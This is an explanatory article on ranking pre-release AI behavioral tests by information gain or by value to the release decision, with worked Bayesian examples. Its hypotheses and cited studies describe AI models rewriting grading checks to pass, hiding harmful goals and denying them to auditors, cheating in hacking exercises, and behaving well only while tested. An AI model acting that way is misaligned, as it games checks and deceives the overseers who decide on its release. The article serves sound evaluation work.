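# Choosing AI Behavioral Tests by Information Gain or by Value to the Release Decision

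## Two ways to score a behavioral test

A behavioral test is a scenario or set of prompts that evaluators give an AI model to record what it does. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and they can devise many more than they have time to run. Choosing among them is a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which experiments to run. The field has two standard scores for a candidate experiment. Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much the experimenter should expect to learn from it. Value of information (VOI) measures how much the experimenter should expect it to improve the outcome of a later decision.

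Suppose a developer has a newly trained model, several hundred candidate tests and two weeks of evaluators' time. At the end of the two weeks, the company will release the model to everyone, release it in restricted form (for example, only to vetted customers or without access to certain tools), train it further to fix problems, or withhold it. The best choice depends on what the model is trying to achieve, which nobody can observe directly. The evaluators therefore work with goal hypotheses, which are candidate accounts of what the model is trying to achieve, such as doing what its users intend or earning a high mark from whoever is grading it.

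A goal hypothesis is useful for choosing tests only if it gives a probability to each outcome of each test on the list. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) likewise require that every design problem include a statistical model of what the experiment might produce. So if two goal hypotheses predict the same behavior in every available test, no amount of testing will change their relative odds, even if they predict very different behavior after release.

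### Updating on one test

A small example with illustrative figures will define the terms. Evaluators have two hypotheses about a model. Under the harmless one, the model tries to do the work that users ask for. Under the harmful one, it tries to get a passing grade by any means, including deception. The evaluators give the model a programming task that it cannot complete honestly, leave the file of grading checks editable, and record whether the model rewrites the checks.

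Before the test, the evaluators think the harmful hypothesis 20 percent likely and the harmless one 80 percent likely. These probabilities are the prior. The evaluators also judge that a model with the harmful goal would rewrite the checks 70 percent of the time, and that a model with the harmless goal would do so 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it misread the task. The probability of an outcome under a given hypothesis is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the result is in. Writing *g* for a goal hypothesis and *y* for an outcome:

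$$P(g\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid g)\,P(g)}{P(y)}$$

Of 100 models in this position, 20 would have the harmful goal, and 14 of those would rewrite the checks. Of the 80 harmless models, 8 would also rewrite the checks. So 14 of the 22 models that rewrite the checks are harmful, which makes the posterior probability of harm 64 percent. Among the 78 that leave the checks alone, 6 are harmful, or about 8 percent.

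The two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, average to the evaluators' starting 20 percent, as they would for any test. Evaluators who expected a test to raise their suspicion on average would already have reason to be more suspicious. They can expect the result to move their beliefs toward one hypothesis or the other, and EIG and VOI measure the spread of the possible posteriors in different ways.

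### Expected information gain

Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, reduces a set of probabilities to a single figure in bits:

$$H(G)=-\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain. With two hypotheses, it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely. The evaluators' prior of 20 and 80 percent has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the model leaves the checks alone, entropy drops to 0.39 bits. If it rewrites them, entropy rises to 0.95 bits, because one hypothesis now has a probability of 64 percent, which is close to an even split. A result can therefore leave the evaluators less certain even though they have learned something important.

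EIG is the average fall in entropy over the goal hypotheses that the experimenter should expect from the test:

$$\mathrm{EIG}=H(G)-\sum_y P(y)\,H(G\mid Y=y)$$

Here the average entropy after the test is 0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.39, or 0.51 bits, so the EIG is 0.21 bits. A single result can raise the entropy, but the average after the test is never higher than the entropy before it. As Huan and colleagues note, EIG is zero only when the outcome is statistically independent of the hypothesis.

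The same quantity has another form, which starts from the outcome *Y* instead of the hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{EIG}=H(Y)-\sum_g P(g)\,H(Y\mid G=g)$$

The evaluators' uncertainty about whether the model will rewrite the checks is 0.76 bits. If they knew the model's goal, they would still have 0.55 bits of uncertainty on average, because neither kind of model behaves the same way every time. The difference is again 0.21 bits. This version of the calculation is often more useful for inventing tests, because it shows that a high-scoring test has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew the model's goal. A scenario scores low if every model behaves well in it, since the result is already easy to predict, or if every model behaves erratically, since the result would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the goal.

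Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call EIG the most commonly used objective in the field and typically the best-performing one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) also describes it as widely adopted. In principle, estimating EIG requires only a process that generates hypotheses and outcomes together, in the right proportions. When a test has a handful of possible outcomes, such as rewriting or not rewriting a file, the sums above take seconds. When the outcome is a long transcript, the number of possible outcomes is enormous, and the usual estimators need a separate inner calculation for every outcome they sample. This makes them slow and, for any finite amount of computing, biased.

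The quality of the inputs is a harder problem. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the assumed model matches the process that produces the data, and that experimenters who cannot build an accurate model may do better with rules of thumb. For behavioral tests, that warning applies mostly to the likelihoods. Someone has to estimate how often an AI model with a particular goal would rewrite the checks, and an error in that estimate directly affects both the information gain score and VOI, which starts from the same prior and likelihoods.

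EIG also depends on how finely the evaluators divide up the hypotheses. Renaming hypotheses doesn't change a test's score, but merging several into one can only lower it or leave it unchanged, a result that Huan and colleagues credit to the statistician José Bernardo. So an evaluator who splits the harmful hypothesis into five varieties raises the scores of tests that tell the varieties apart, whether or not the company would treat them differently.

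### Value of information

The EIG formula doesn't account for what the developer will do with the answer. VOI also requires a list of actions and a utility for each action under each hypothesis. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the developer can only release or withhold the model. Releasing a harmless model has a utility of 10, releasing a harmful one has a utility of −30, and withholding either has a utility of 0.

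The two actions have equal expected utility at one particular probability of harm, the action threshold. If *B* is what the company gains by releasing a harmless model instead of withholding it, and *L* is what it loses by releasing a harmful one, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{B}{B+L}$$

In the example, the threshold is 10/40, or 25 percent. The company should release the model below that threshold and withhold it above. *The threshold model revisited* recounts how Pauker and Kassirer used the same idea in medicine to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat. The physician can prescribe an antibiotic without being sure that the cause is a streptococcal infection, as long as the infection is probable enough that the drug's likely benefit outweighs its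 harms.

VOI is the expected utility of deciding after the test minus the expected utility of deciding now, before anyone subtracts the cost of the test:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\sum_y P(y)\max_a\sum_g P(g\mid y)\,U(a,g)\;-\;\max_a\sum_g P(g)\,U(a,g)$$

If the company decides now, with a 20 percent probability of harm, it should release, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it runs the test and the model rewrites the checks, the probability of harm rises to 64 percent and the company withholds, for a utility of 0. If the model leaves the checks alone, the probability of harm falls to 8 percent and the company releases, for an expected utility of 6.9. The model has a 78 percent probability of leaving the checks alone, so deciding after the test has an expected utility of 0.78 × 6.9 = 5.4, and the VOI is 5.4 − 2 = 3.4.

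A test that revealed the true hypothesis would do better still. The company would release the model in the 80 percent of cases in which it is harmless and withhold it in the rest, for an expected utility of 8. Subtracting the 2 it can expect without a test gives 6, the value of perfect information. No test of these hypotheses can be worth more, and the company can calculate this limit before designing any test. According to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, the same calculation lets conservation planners direct monitoring toward the uncertainties that matter most for the actions they can take.

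VOI is in the same units as the consequences of the release decision, so a developer can compare it with the cost of a test and stop when no remaining test, or batch of tests, is worth its cost. EIG is measured in bits. An evaluator can rank tests by EIG, or divide it by testing time to get bits per hour, but can't tell from EIG alone whether 0.21 bits is worth another day's delay.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses a graph that explains most of how VOI behaves. The horizontal axis is the probability of harm and the vertical axis is expected utility, so each action is a straight line. The upper edge of these lines shows the best the developer can do at each probability, and it forms a curve that never bends downward. A test with two possible results replaces the prior with one of two posteriors, one on each side of it. A straight line connecting the points on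 the curve at those posteriors shows, at the prior, the expected utility of deciding after the test. The VOI is the gap between that line and the curve at the prior. In the example, the line is at 5.4 there and the curve is at 2.

A line between two points on such a curve never runs below it, so the gap is never negative. Skyrms also gives the argument in algebra. The expected payoff is a sum over the possible test results. A developer who decides after the test can choose the best action for each result, while one who decides now must choose a single action for all of them. The developer who waits can still choose that same action every time, so waiting cannot lower the expected payoff.

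The gap is zero when the same action is best after every result, because both posteriors then lie on the same straight segment of the curve. In the table below, the test, the prior and the likelihoods stay fixed, and only the loss from releasing a harmful model changes.

| Loss from releasing a harmful model | Action threshold | Best action now | If the model rewrites the checks | If it leaves them alone | EIG (bits) | Value of perfect information | VOI |
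|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | Release | Release | Release | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 25% | Release | Withhold | Release | 0.21 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 5% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | 0.21 | 8 | 0 |

The EIG is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the utilities. With a loss of 5, the company would release the model even after an alarming result. With a loss of 200, the value of perfect information is highest, but this test is worth nothing by itself, because a good result still leaves an 8 percent probability of harm and the company will accept only about 5 percent. The company would need stronger evidence of safety than one run can provide.

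If the company can also restrict the release or repair the model, the picture has more lines and, usually, more thresholds. Restricted release might be best in a middle band, where the model is too doubtful for general use but not doubtful enough to withhold. A test can then have value because it could move the company from general to restricted release, even if no result would lead it to withhold the model.

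The guarantee that VOI is never negative depends on conditions that Skyrms spells out. Running the test must not itself change the facts that matter, and the same actions must be open afterward. His example of a failure is lighting a match to check that it is dry, which leaves the match unusable. Testing past a contractual launch date likewise removes the option of launching on time. The decision maker must also be certain of updating by Bayes' rule and then taking the best action, which is a strong assumption for a company under commercial pressure. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general claim, without its presuppositions, clearly false. However, the evidence does not have to make anything certain. Paul Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* showed that the result still holds when evidence only shifts the decision maker's probabilities,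 as when evaluators cannot quite agree on whether a transcript shows deception.

### Where the two measures came from

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley (1956) used Shannon's entropy, from communication theory, to choose experiments. He meant this for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world." *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes how Lindley broadened this approach in a 1972 review, making it part of a general theory in which the experimenter maximizes expected utility and information is one utility among others. In 1979 Bernardo proved that expected information gain (EIG) is itself the value of a certain kind of decision, in which one reports one's probabilities under a logarithmic scoring rule.

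The decision measure developed separately, and closer to business. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies VOI to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to the work of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, they set out to make utility and subjective probability usable in the economic analysis of ordinary sampling problems, such as how large a sample is worth paying for. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) developed the approach for engineers and described perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant. The most a decision-maker should pay the clairvoyant is an upper limit on the value of any real investigation. Howard criticized Shannon's theory because probabilities without consequences cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to the person deciding.

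The proof that free information never hurts goes back further than either measure. Writers usually cite a short 1967 note by I. J. Good, but Skyrms points out that Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954 and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

A developer choosing tests for a new model has a decision to make and a limited budget for informing it, which is the situation Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard described. The developer also wants to understand the model, and understanding was Lindley's purpose. It may be easier for the developer to agree on hypotheses than on how bad a harmful release would be. Which tests does each score rank first, and when would the difference change what the company does with the model?

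## One release decision worked out in numbers

The probabilities and utilities in this example are invented. A developer must decide whether to release or withhold a new model. The developer's evaluators consider three hypotheses about the model's goals. They think there is a 50 percent chance that it has the goals the developer intended, a 45 percent chance that it has those goals plus a harmless quirk that nobody asked for, and a 5 percent chance that it has a harmful goal it would try to hide.

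Quirks of this kind do occur. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions.

In the example, releasing the model has a utility of 10 if it has the intended goals or the quirk, and −100 if it has the harmful goal. Withholding it has a utility of 0. The probability of the harmful goal is 5 percent, so releasing now has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. The action threshold is a harmful-goal probability of 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. Perfect information would raise the expected utility to 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so it is worth 5.0.

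The 5 percent probability of harm is below the 9.1 percent threshold, so without more testing the company would release. A test has value only if one of its results could raise that probability above the threshold. Allenbrand (2026) proves the general version of this condition in *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests for patients.

### Three tests and their scores

Test 1 is a quirk probe. Evaluators give the model a set of prompts likely to bring out the odd habit, and they record a flag if it appears. Test 2 is a tempting opportunity for harm, such as a simulated workplace in which the model could do serious damage and apparently get away with it. The evaluators record a flag if the model takes the opportunity. Test 3 is a noisy audit, in which an investigator questions the model for a limited time and flags anything suspicious. The evaluators estimate these probabilities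 of a flag:

| Test | Intended goals | Harmless quirk | Covert harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quirk probe | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 2. Tempting opportunity | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| 3. Noisy audit | 20% | 20% | 30% |

A test as sharp as Test 1 is plausible for some habits. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built a tool that generates behavioral tests automatically and tried it on ten models they had instructed to show a particular quirk. For nine of the ten, the tests clearly separated the quirky model from the same model without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often as the quirky one.

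Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after each result:

| Test result | Probability of this result | Intended goals | Harmless quirk | Harmful goal | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | Release |
| Test 1: flag | 45.5% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 0.5% | Release |
| Test 1: no flag | 54.5% | 87.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% | Release |
| Test 2: flag | 2.95% | 16.9% | 15.3% | 67.8% | Withhold |
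| Test 2: no flag | 97.05% | 51.0% | 45.9% | 3.1% | Release |
| Test 3: flag | 20.5% | 48.8% | 43.9% | 7.3% | Release |
| Test 3: no flag | 79.5% | 50.3% | 45.3% | 4.4% | Release |

Counting models makes the harmful column easier to follow. Of 10,000 models in this position, 500 would have the harmful goal. In Test 1, 475 of those would show no quirk, along with 4,750 models with the intended goals and 225 quirky ones, so 475 of the 5,450 unflagged models, or 8.7 percent, would be harmful. In Test 2, 200 harmful models and 95 others would take the opportunity, so 68 percent of the flagged models would be harmful. In Test 3, the investigator would flag 150 harmful models and 1,900 others, so 7.3 percent of the flagged models would be harmful.

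Only Test 2 has a result that changes the decision. Because the company would release by default, a test earns its value from the cases in which it leads the company to withhold. Each harmful model withheld saves 100, and each harmless one withheld forgoes 10. Writing *h* for the harmful goal and *y* for a result, the VOI formula from the previous section reduces to

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\sum_y \max\bigl(0,\;100\,P(h,y)-10\,P(\text{not }h,y)\bigr)$$

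For a flag in Test 2, this is 100 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.0095, or 1.905. For an unflagged model in Test 1, it is 100 × 0.0475 − 10 × 0.4975, or −0.225. Withholding would make the company worse off, so it releases anyway and the test is worth 0. For a flag in Test 3, it is 1.5 − 1.9, which is also negative. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder do the same for medical tests, subtracting the harm of treating healthy people from the benefit of treating ill people.

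The two scores put the tests in different orders:

| Test | EIG (bits) | Gain about harm alone (bits) | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quirk probe | 0.708 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 2. Tempting opportunity | 0.067 | 0.067 | 1.905 |
| 3. Noisy audit | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0 |

The quirk probe has more than ten times the EIG of the tempting opportunity, but its VOI is zero. The tempting opportunity's VOI is 38 percent of the value of perfect information.

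### Why the scores disagree

The evaluators start with 1.23 bits of entropy. Only 0.29 bits concern whether the model is harmful. The other 0.95 bits concern whether a harmless model has the quirk, and this share is large because the odds are close to even. Test 1 removes most of the uncertainty about the quirk. Its EIG is high because a flag is almost as likely as no flag, and the model's goal largely determines which one occurs. However, the company would release a harmless model with or without the quirk, so learning whether it has the quirk doesn't affect the release decision.

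In Test 2, by contrast, the model declines the opportunity about 97 times in 100, and the evaluators' beliefs barely change. A flag raises their probability of harm from 5 to 68 percent and reverses the decision. The entropy over the three hypotheses is still 1.23 bits after a flag, because the evaluators are now unsure in a different way. A flag adds almost nothing to the test's EIG, although it is the only result in the table that would stop the release.

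The middle column of scores uses targeted information gain, which is expected information gain about only the feature of the hypotheses that bears on the decision, here whether the goal is harmful. Grouping the intended goals and the quirk together cuts Test 1's score from 0.708 to 0.031 bits and leaves Test 2's unchanged, so Test 2 ranks first. This only partly fixes the problem, because Test 1 still scores nearly half as much as Test 2. Targeted gain counts any change in the probability of harm, even a rise from 5 to 8.7 percent that doesn't reach the threshold.

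In this example, EIG is higher for a test that cleanly separates the likely hypotheses, while VOI is higher for one that could reveal an unlikely hypothesis under which release would cause a large loss. An evaluator who had time for only one test and chose it by EIG would learn a good deal about the model's habits but release it whatever the result. On average, this would leave the company 1.905 worse off than running Test 2.

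### Running more than one test

A developer would normally run several tests, and the value of a batch can differ from the sum of the tests' individual values. For now, we assume that outcomes are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that if a model's goal is known, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of another.

Suppose the evaluators run Test 3 twice. The probability of harm is 10.6 percent if the investigator flags the model both times, 6.5 percent if it flags the model once, and 3.9 percent if it never does. Only the first is above the threshold, so the company withholds the model only after two flags. Doing so avoids an expected loss of 100 × 0.0045 and forgoes an expected benefit of 10 × 0.038. The two audits together are therefore worth 0.07, although either one alone is worth nothing.

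Tests 1 and 3 also become valuable together. A model that shows no quirk has an 8.7 percent probability of harm, just under the threshold. If the audit then flags the model, the probability rises to 12.5 percent and the company withholds it. The other three combinations of results leave the probability at 7.7 percent or less. The pair is worth 100 × 0.01425 − 10 × 0.0995, or 0.43. The quirk probe helps because it can rule out the most common innocent explanation, which makes a weak warning from the audit count for more.

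*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gives an extreme case. Someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and asks whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help answer the question, but seeing both does. Tests 1 and 3 are a milder case because each alone shifts the probability of harm, but not enough to change the release decision.

The evaluators don't have to run both tests every time. If they start with the quirk probe, they need the audit only if the model shows no quirk, which has a 54.5 percent probability. If they start with the audit, they need the probe only if the audit flags the model, which has a 20.5 percent probability. As Böttcher and Felder point out for medical tests, the order changes the expected cost of getting the information but not its value. If the two tests cost the same, the audit should come first.

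This makes a one-step rule, which scores each test as if it were the last before the decision, unreliable for weak tests. By that rule, Tests 1 and 3 both score zero and an evaluator would never start on either. More runs of the audit show how misleading the first score is:

| Runs of Test 3 | Flags needed to withhold | VOI | VOI per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
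| 5 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 14 | 2.31 | 0.046 |

The value per run rises at first and then falls, because total value follows an S-shaped curve. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a tutorial for laboratory scientists, warns that this curve is almost guaranteed when an experiment can only succeed or fail, and compares relying on one such result to judging a baseball hitter by a single at bat. It recommends scoring each experiment by the highest average value per run it can reach with any number of repetitions. On that score, the noisy audit is worth about 0.06 per run instead of zero. Frazier and Powell conclude in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that, when choosing among many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some and measure the rest properly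 than to spread a small budget over all of them.

Repetition doesn't always help in this way. A textbook exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has two equally likely states and a signal that is right three times in four. The first signal is valuable, but the second adds nothing, because someone who has already followed the first has no reason to switch when the second disagrees. In the audit example, one flag is too weak to act on, but two are enough.

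Adding Test 1, Test 3, or both to Test 2 leaves the value at 1.905, the same as for Test 2 alone, because the added results can't change the release decision. If the model declines the tempting opportunity, its probability of harm is 3.1 percent, and no combination of results from the other two tests can raise that to the 9.1 percent threshold. If the model takes the opportunity, no combination can bring the probability back below the threshold. A second independent run of Test 2 would raise the total value to 3.01.

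All of these totals depend on the independence assumption, especially those for the weak tests. An investigator might flag a harmless model because of an odd turn of phrase, and a second investigator could easily make the same mistake. If there is more than about a 15 percent chance that the second audit simply reproduces the first one's result, two audits are worth nothing again. Allenbrand gives the same warning about laboratory tests, where correlated results can make a second test look more valuable than it is, and recommends estimating from data how the second result depends on the first.

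### Adding the option of a repair

So far the company has treated a quirky model like one with the intended goals. Suppose instead that users dislike the quirk, and that the company can delay the release to train it away. The repair doesn't affect a covert harmful goal, which nobody has noticed.

| Action | Intended goals | Harmless quirk | Covert harmful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 4 | −100 |
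| Repair, then release | 8 | 8 | −100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before any testing, releasing now is worth 1.8 and repairing first is worth 2.6, so the company repairs. The harmful goal leads to the same loss under either action, so the choice depends only on the other two hypotheses. Repairing is better whenever the quirk is more than half as likely as the intended goals.

If the probe in Test 1 flags the quirk, the company repairs the model, for an expected utility of 7.41. If it doesn't, the company releases the model without repair, for an expected utility of 0.17. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 3.46, and subtracting the 2.6 available without a test leaves a VOI of 0.86. The prior and the flag probabilities haven't changed, so the EIG is still 0.708 bits.

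All of the gain comes from the unflagged models, which the company would otherwise have repaired unnecessarily. Withholding them would be nearly as good as releasing them, because their probability of harm is still 8.7 percent. Test 2 has a VOI of 1.92 in this version and remains the best single test. But Test 1, the quirk probe, which previously added nothing to the batch, now adds 0.85, bringing the VOI of the two tests together to 2.78. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) makes the general point that the same two signals can replace each other in one decision and reinforce each other in another.

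Working developers know this use of testing well. *From More to Better* (2026) notes that a test of one debugging task can help engineers find and fix a weakness in a coding agent, whether or not the weakness is serious enough to block a launch. The test's value then depends on the company's ability to fix the weakness. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) states this dependence as a formal proposition about deployed agents.

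A repair may no longer be available by the time a test finds the problem. OpenAI dealt with the goblins by dropping the reward that favored them and filtering the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For that model, it added an instruction to its coding tool instead. If the quirk probe in the example returns its result after training has started, the repair may be more expensive or less thorough, which would lower the probe's VOI.

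### How much depends on the invented figures

In the original choice between releasing and withholding, Test 1 has a value of exactly zero, but this result is fragile. Even a perfect quirk detector could only eliminate the quirk hypothesis, which would leave the harmful goal with 5 parts in 55, or 1/11. That exactly equals the action threshold, a coincidence of the invented priors. With a slightly higher prior probability of harm, the same probe would start to affect the decision.

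The next table varies that prior and keeps the intended goals and the quirk in their original ratio of 10 to 9.

| Prior probability of harmful goal | Best action now | VOI of Test 1 | VOI of Test 2 | VOI of Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 0 | 1.91 | 0 |
| 8% | Release | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.56 |
| 10% | Withhold | 3.79 | 2.91 | 0.20 |
| 20% | Withhold | 2.81 | 0 | 0 |

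Test 1, the quirk probe, gains value once the prior passes 5.2 percent, and it overtakes Test 2 at about 8.5 percent. At 10 percent the company would withhold the model by default, so a test is useful if its result can justify release. A flag from the quirk probe can, because harmful models rarely show the quirk, and a flag therefore lowers the probability of harm to about 1 percent. A model that declines the tempting opportunity in Test 2 provides weaker reassurance, since a harmful model would also decline 60 percent of the time. Both scores would then rank Test 1 first.

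EIG also depends on the prior, as *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* notes for medical tests. But across the table, the EIG of Test 1 stays between 0.68 and 0.71 bits, while its VOI rises from 0 to 3.79 and then falls to 2.81. An evaluator unsure whether the prior should be 5 or 10 percent would rank the tests confidently by EIG but much less confidently by VOI.

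Allenbrand runs a similar check on a patient with suspected sepsis. A blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, can change the treatment decision when the prior probability of sepsis is between about 13 and 65 percent. For the weaker lactate test, the range is only about 23 to 45 percent. In the release example, Test 2 can change the decision when the prior is between about 0.25 and 14 percent, and Test 3 only when it is between 6.25 and 10.3 percent. Publishing such a range would let readers with a different prior see whether the recommendation still applies.

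The utilities matter in the same way. With the prior back at 5 percent, Test 1 becomes valuable once the loss from releasing a harmful model exceeds about 105. At a loss of 120, Test 1 is worth about 0.7 and Test 2 about 2.3. Few developers could say whether the right figure is 100 or 120, so a VOI of exactly zero near the threshold is a poor reason to discard a test permanently. Test 2's advantage is less sensitive at this prior, because an alarming result raises the probability that the model is harmful far above the threshold.

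The flag probabilities are the least certain inputs, and experiments give some idea of their range. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors and deny them, then had an automated investigator try to identify each model's hidden behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58 percent using its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. A tool meant to make the target more honest by altering its internal activity lowered the rate to 22.3 percent.

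If those success rates replace the 30 percent in Test 3 and the false-alarm rate stays at 20 percent, a single audit is still worth nothing at 35.5 percent but is worth 1.0 at 58 percent. The choice of auditing tool could therefore decide whether the audit belongs on the list. The comparison is rough, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. The success rate also varied with how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model, which evaluators of a new model would not know.

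The 1 percent flag rate for harmless models in Test 2 may be too low. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave leading models hacking exercises with set limits and counted any banned shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1 percent. A banned shortcut is much less serious than the harm in Test 2, but these figures suggest that models may take some kinds of bait for ordinary reasons. If the flag rate for harmless models were 12 percent, a flag would raise the probability of harm to only 15 percent, and the test would be worth 0.86.

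A more troublesome possibility is that the 40 percent flag rate for harmful models is too high. A harmful model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and could then behave well until the test is over. If this rate fell to 10 percent, Test 2 would be worth 0.41. Below 1.9 percent, it would be worth nothing.

Running the test again might not help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyzes a model that sometimes sees unmistakable evidence of whether it is being tested or has been released, such as something that could appear only after release. If the model can count on seeing such evidence eventually, it can comply in every test and defect later, and more tests may not raise the chance of catching it. The second run of Test 2 would then be worth nothing, instead of the calculated 1.1.

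## Mathematical results on when the two rankings agree

In the worked example, the quirk probe had the highest expected information gain (EIG), while the tempting opportunity had the highest value of information (VOI). But the tempting opportunity scored higher than the noisy audit on both measures. That order follows from a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, so it doesn't depend on the invented prior or utilities.

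### Tests that are better for every decision

An evaluator who has run the tempting opportunity can imitate the noisy audit without running it. The evaluator randomly flags 45.4 percent of the models that took the opportunity and 19.7 percent of those that declined. This procedure flags 20 percent of harmless models and 30 percent of harmful ones, just as the audit does. So any rule for acting on the audit would work equally well with the imitation. A company that sees the original result can always do at least as well as one that sees the audit, because the random choices only add noise.

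Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that if adding noise to one experiment can reproduce another, the first is at least as good for every possible set of actions and losses. He also proved the converse for two hypotheses, that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general form of the equivalence, with no limit on the number of outcomes.

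The theorem covers both scores because spreading out the posteriors never lowers either one. Each posterior from the noisier test is an average of posteriors from the cleaner test, so the cleaner test's posteriors are more spread out. The average of any convex function (one whose graph never bends downward) is at least as high over the more spread-out set. The upper edge of the utility lines, which determines VOI, is convex, and so is negative entropy, which determines EIG.

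The theorem answers some practical questions without any estimate of the stakes. Suppose the person grading transcripts of the tempting opportunity misses a quarter of the models that take it and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that decline. The test's EIG falls from 0.067 to 0.023 bits and its VOI from 1.9 to 1.1, so a better grader raises both scores. A full transcript is also at least as good as a pass-or-fail mark, because anyone who has the transcript can work out the mark. Blackwell also proved that the order holds for batches of independent experiments, so replacing the audit with the tempting opportunity can't lower the value of a batch that doesn't already include the tempting opportunity. The theorem ignores costs, so a noisier test may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper.

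Most pairs of tests have no such order. The quirk probe flags models with the intended goals and models with the harmful goal equally often. Adding noise can't make those two rates differ, as they do in the tempting opportunity. The tempting opportunity, in turn, can't distinguish the intended goals from the quirk.

Two tests can lack an order even when there are only two hypotheses, so which one is worth more can depend on the prior. Blackwell showed that the comparison in this case depends only on two error rates, which here are how often a test misses a harmful model and how often it flags a harmless one. In the opening example, the test with editable grading checks catches 70 percent of harmful models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. The tempting-opportunity test catches 40 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent. With the 5 percent prior and the same release utilities, the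 grading-check test is worth 2.55 and the tempting-opportunity test 1.91. With a 1 percent prior, the tempting-opportunity test is worth 0.30, while the grading-check test is worth nothing because a flag raises the probability of harm to only 6.6 percent, which is too low to change the release decision.

At the 5 percent prior, these two tests provide almost the same information about harm (0.068 and 0.067 bits), but one is worth a third more than the other. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a decision problem in which changing a signal's noise raises expected utility but lowers the information the signal carries. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the altered signal is neither a cleaner nor a noisier version of the original.

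### EIG as the value of a particular decision

EIG seems to involve no decision at all. But suppose the evaluator's only action is to report a probability for each goal hypothesis, and the company pays the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to the true one. An evaluator with beliefs *p* who reports *q* expects to receive

$$\sum_g p(g)\log_2 q(g)$$

This sum is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the evaluator should report honestly. The expected payment is then minus the entropy of *p*. A test raises the expected payment by the average fall in entropy, which is the EIG. For this evaluator, EIG and VOI are equal, so they always rank tests identically.

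Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used this argument to show that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. His motive was that scientists usually have no clear idea of the utility of their results. A web article with the same title sets out the conditions that lead to the logarithm. The payment must make honesty the only best policy, and it must be local, meaning it depends only on the probability reported for the hypothesis that turns out to be true. Among smooth payment rules, only the logarithm meets both conditions, apart from changes of scale and added amounts that the report can't affect.

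Locality is the harder condition to justify. With only two hypotheses, every payment rule satisfies it, because the probability reported for "harmful" determines the one reported for "harmless". Bernardo's argument therefore supports entropy when evaluators must report on three or more hypotheses. If the question is only whether a model is harmful, the argument gives no reason to prefer entropy to, say, squared error.

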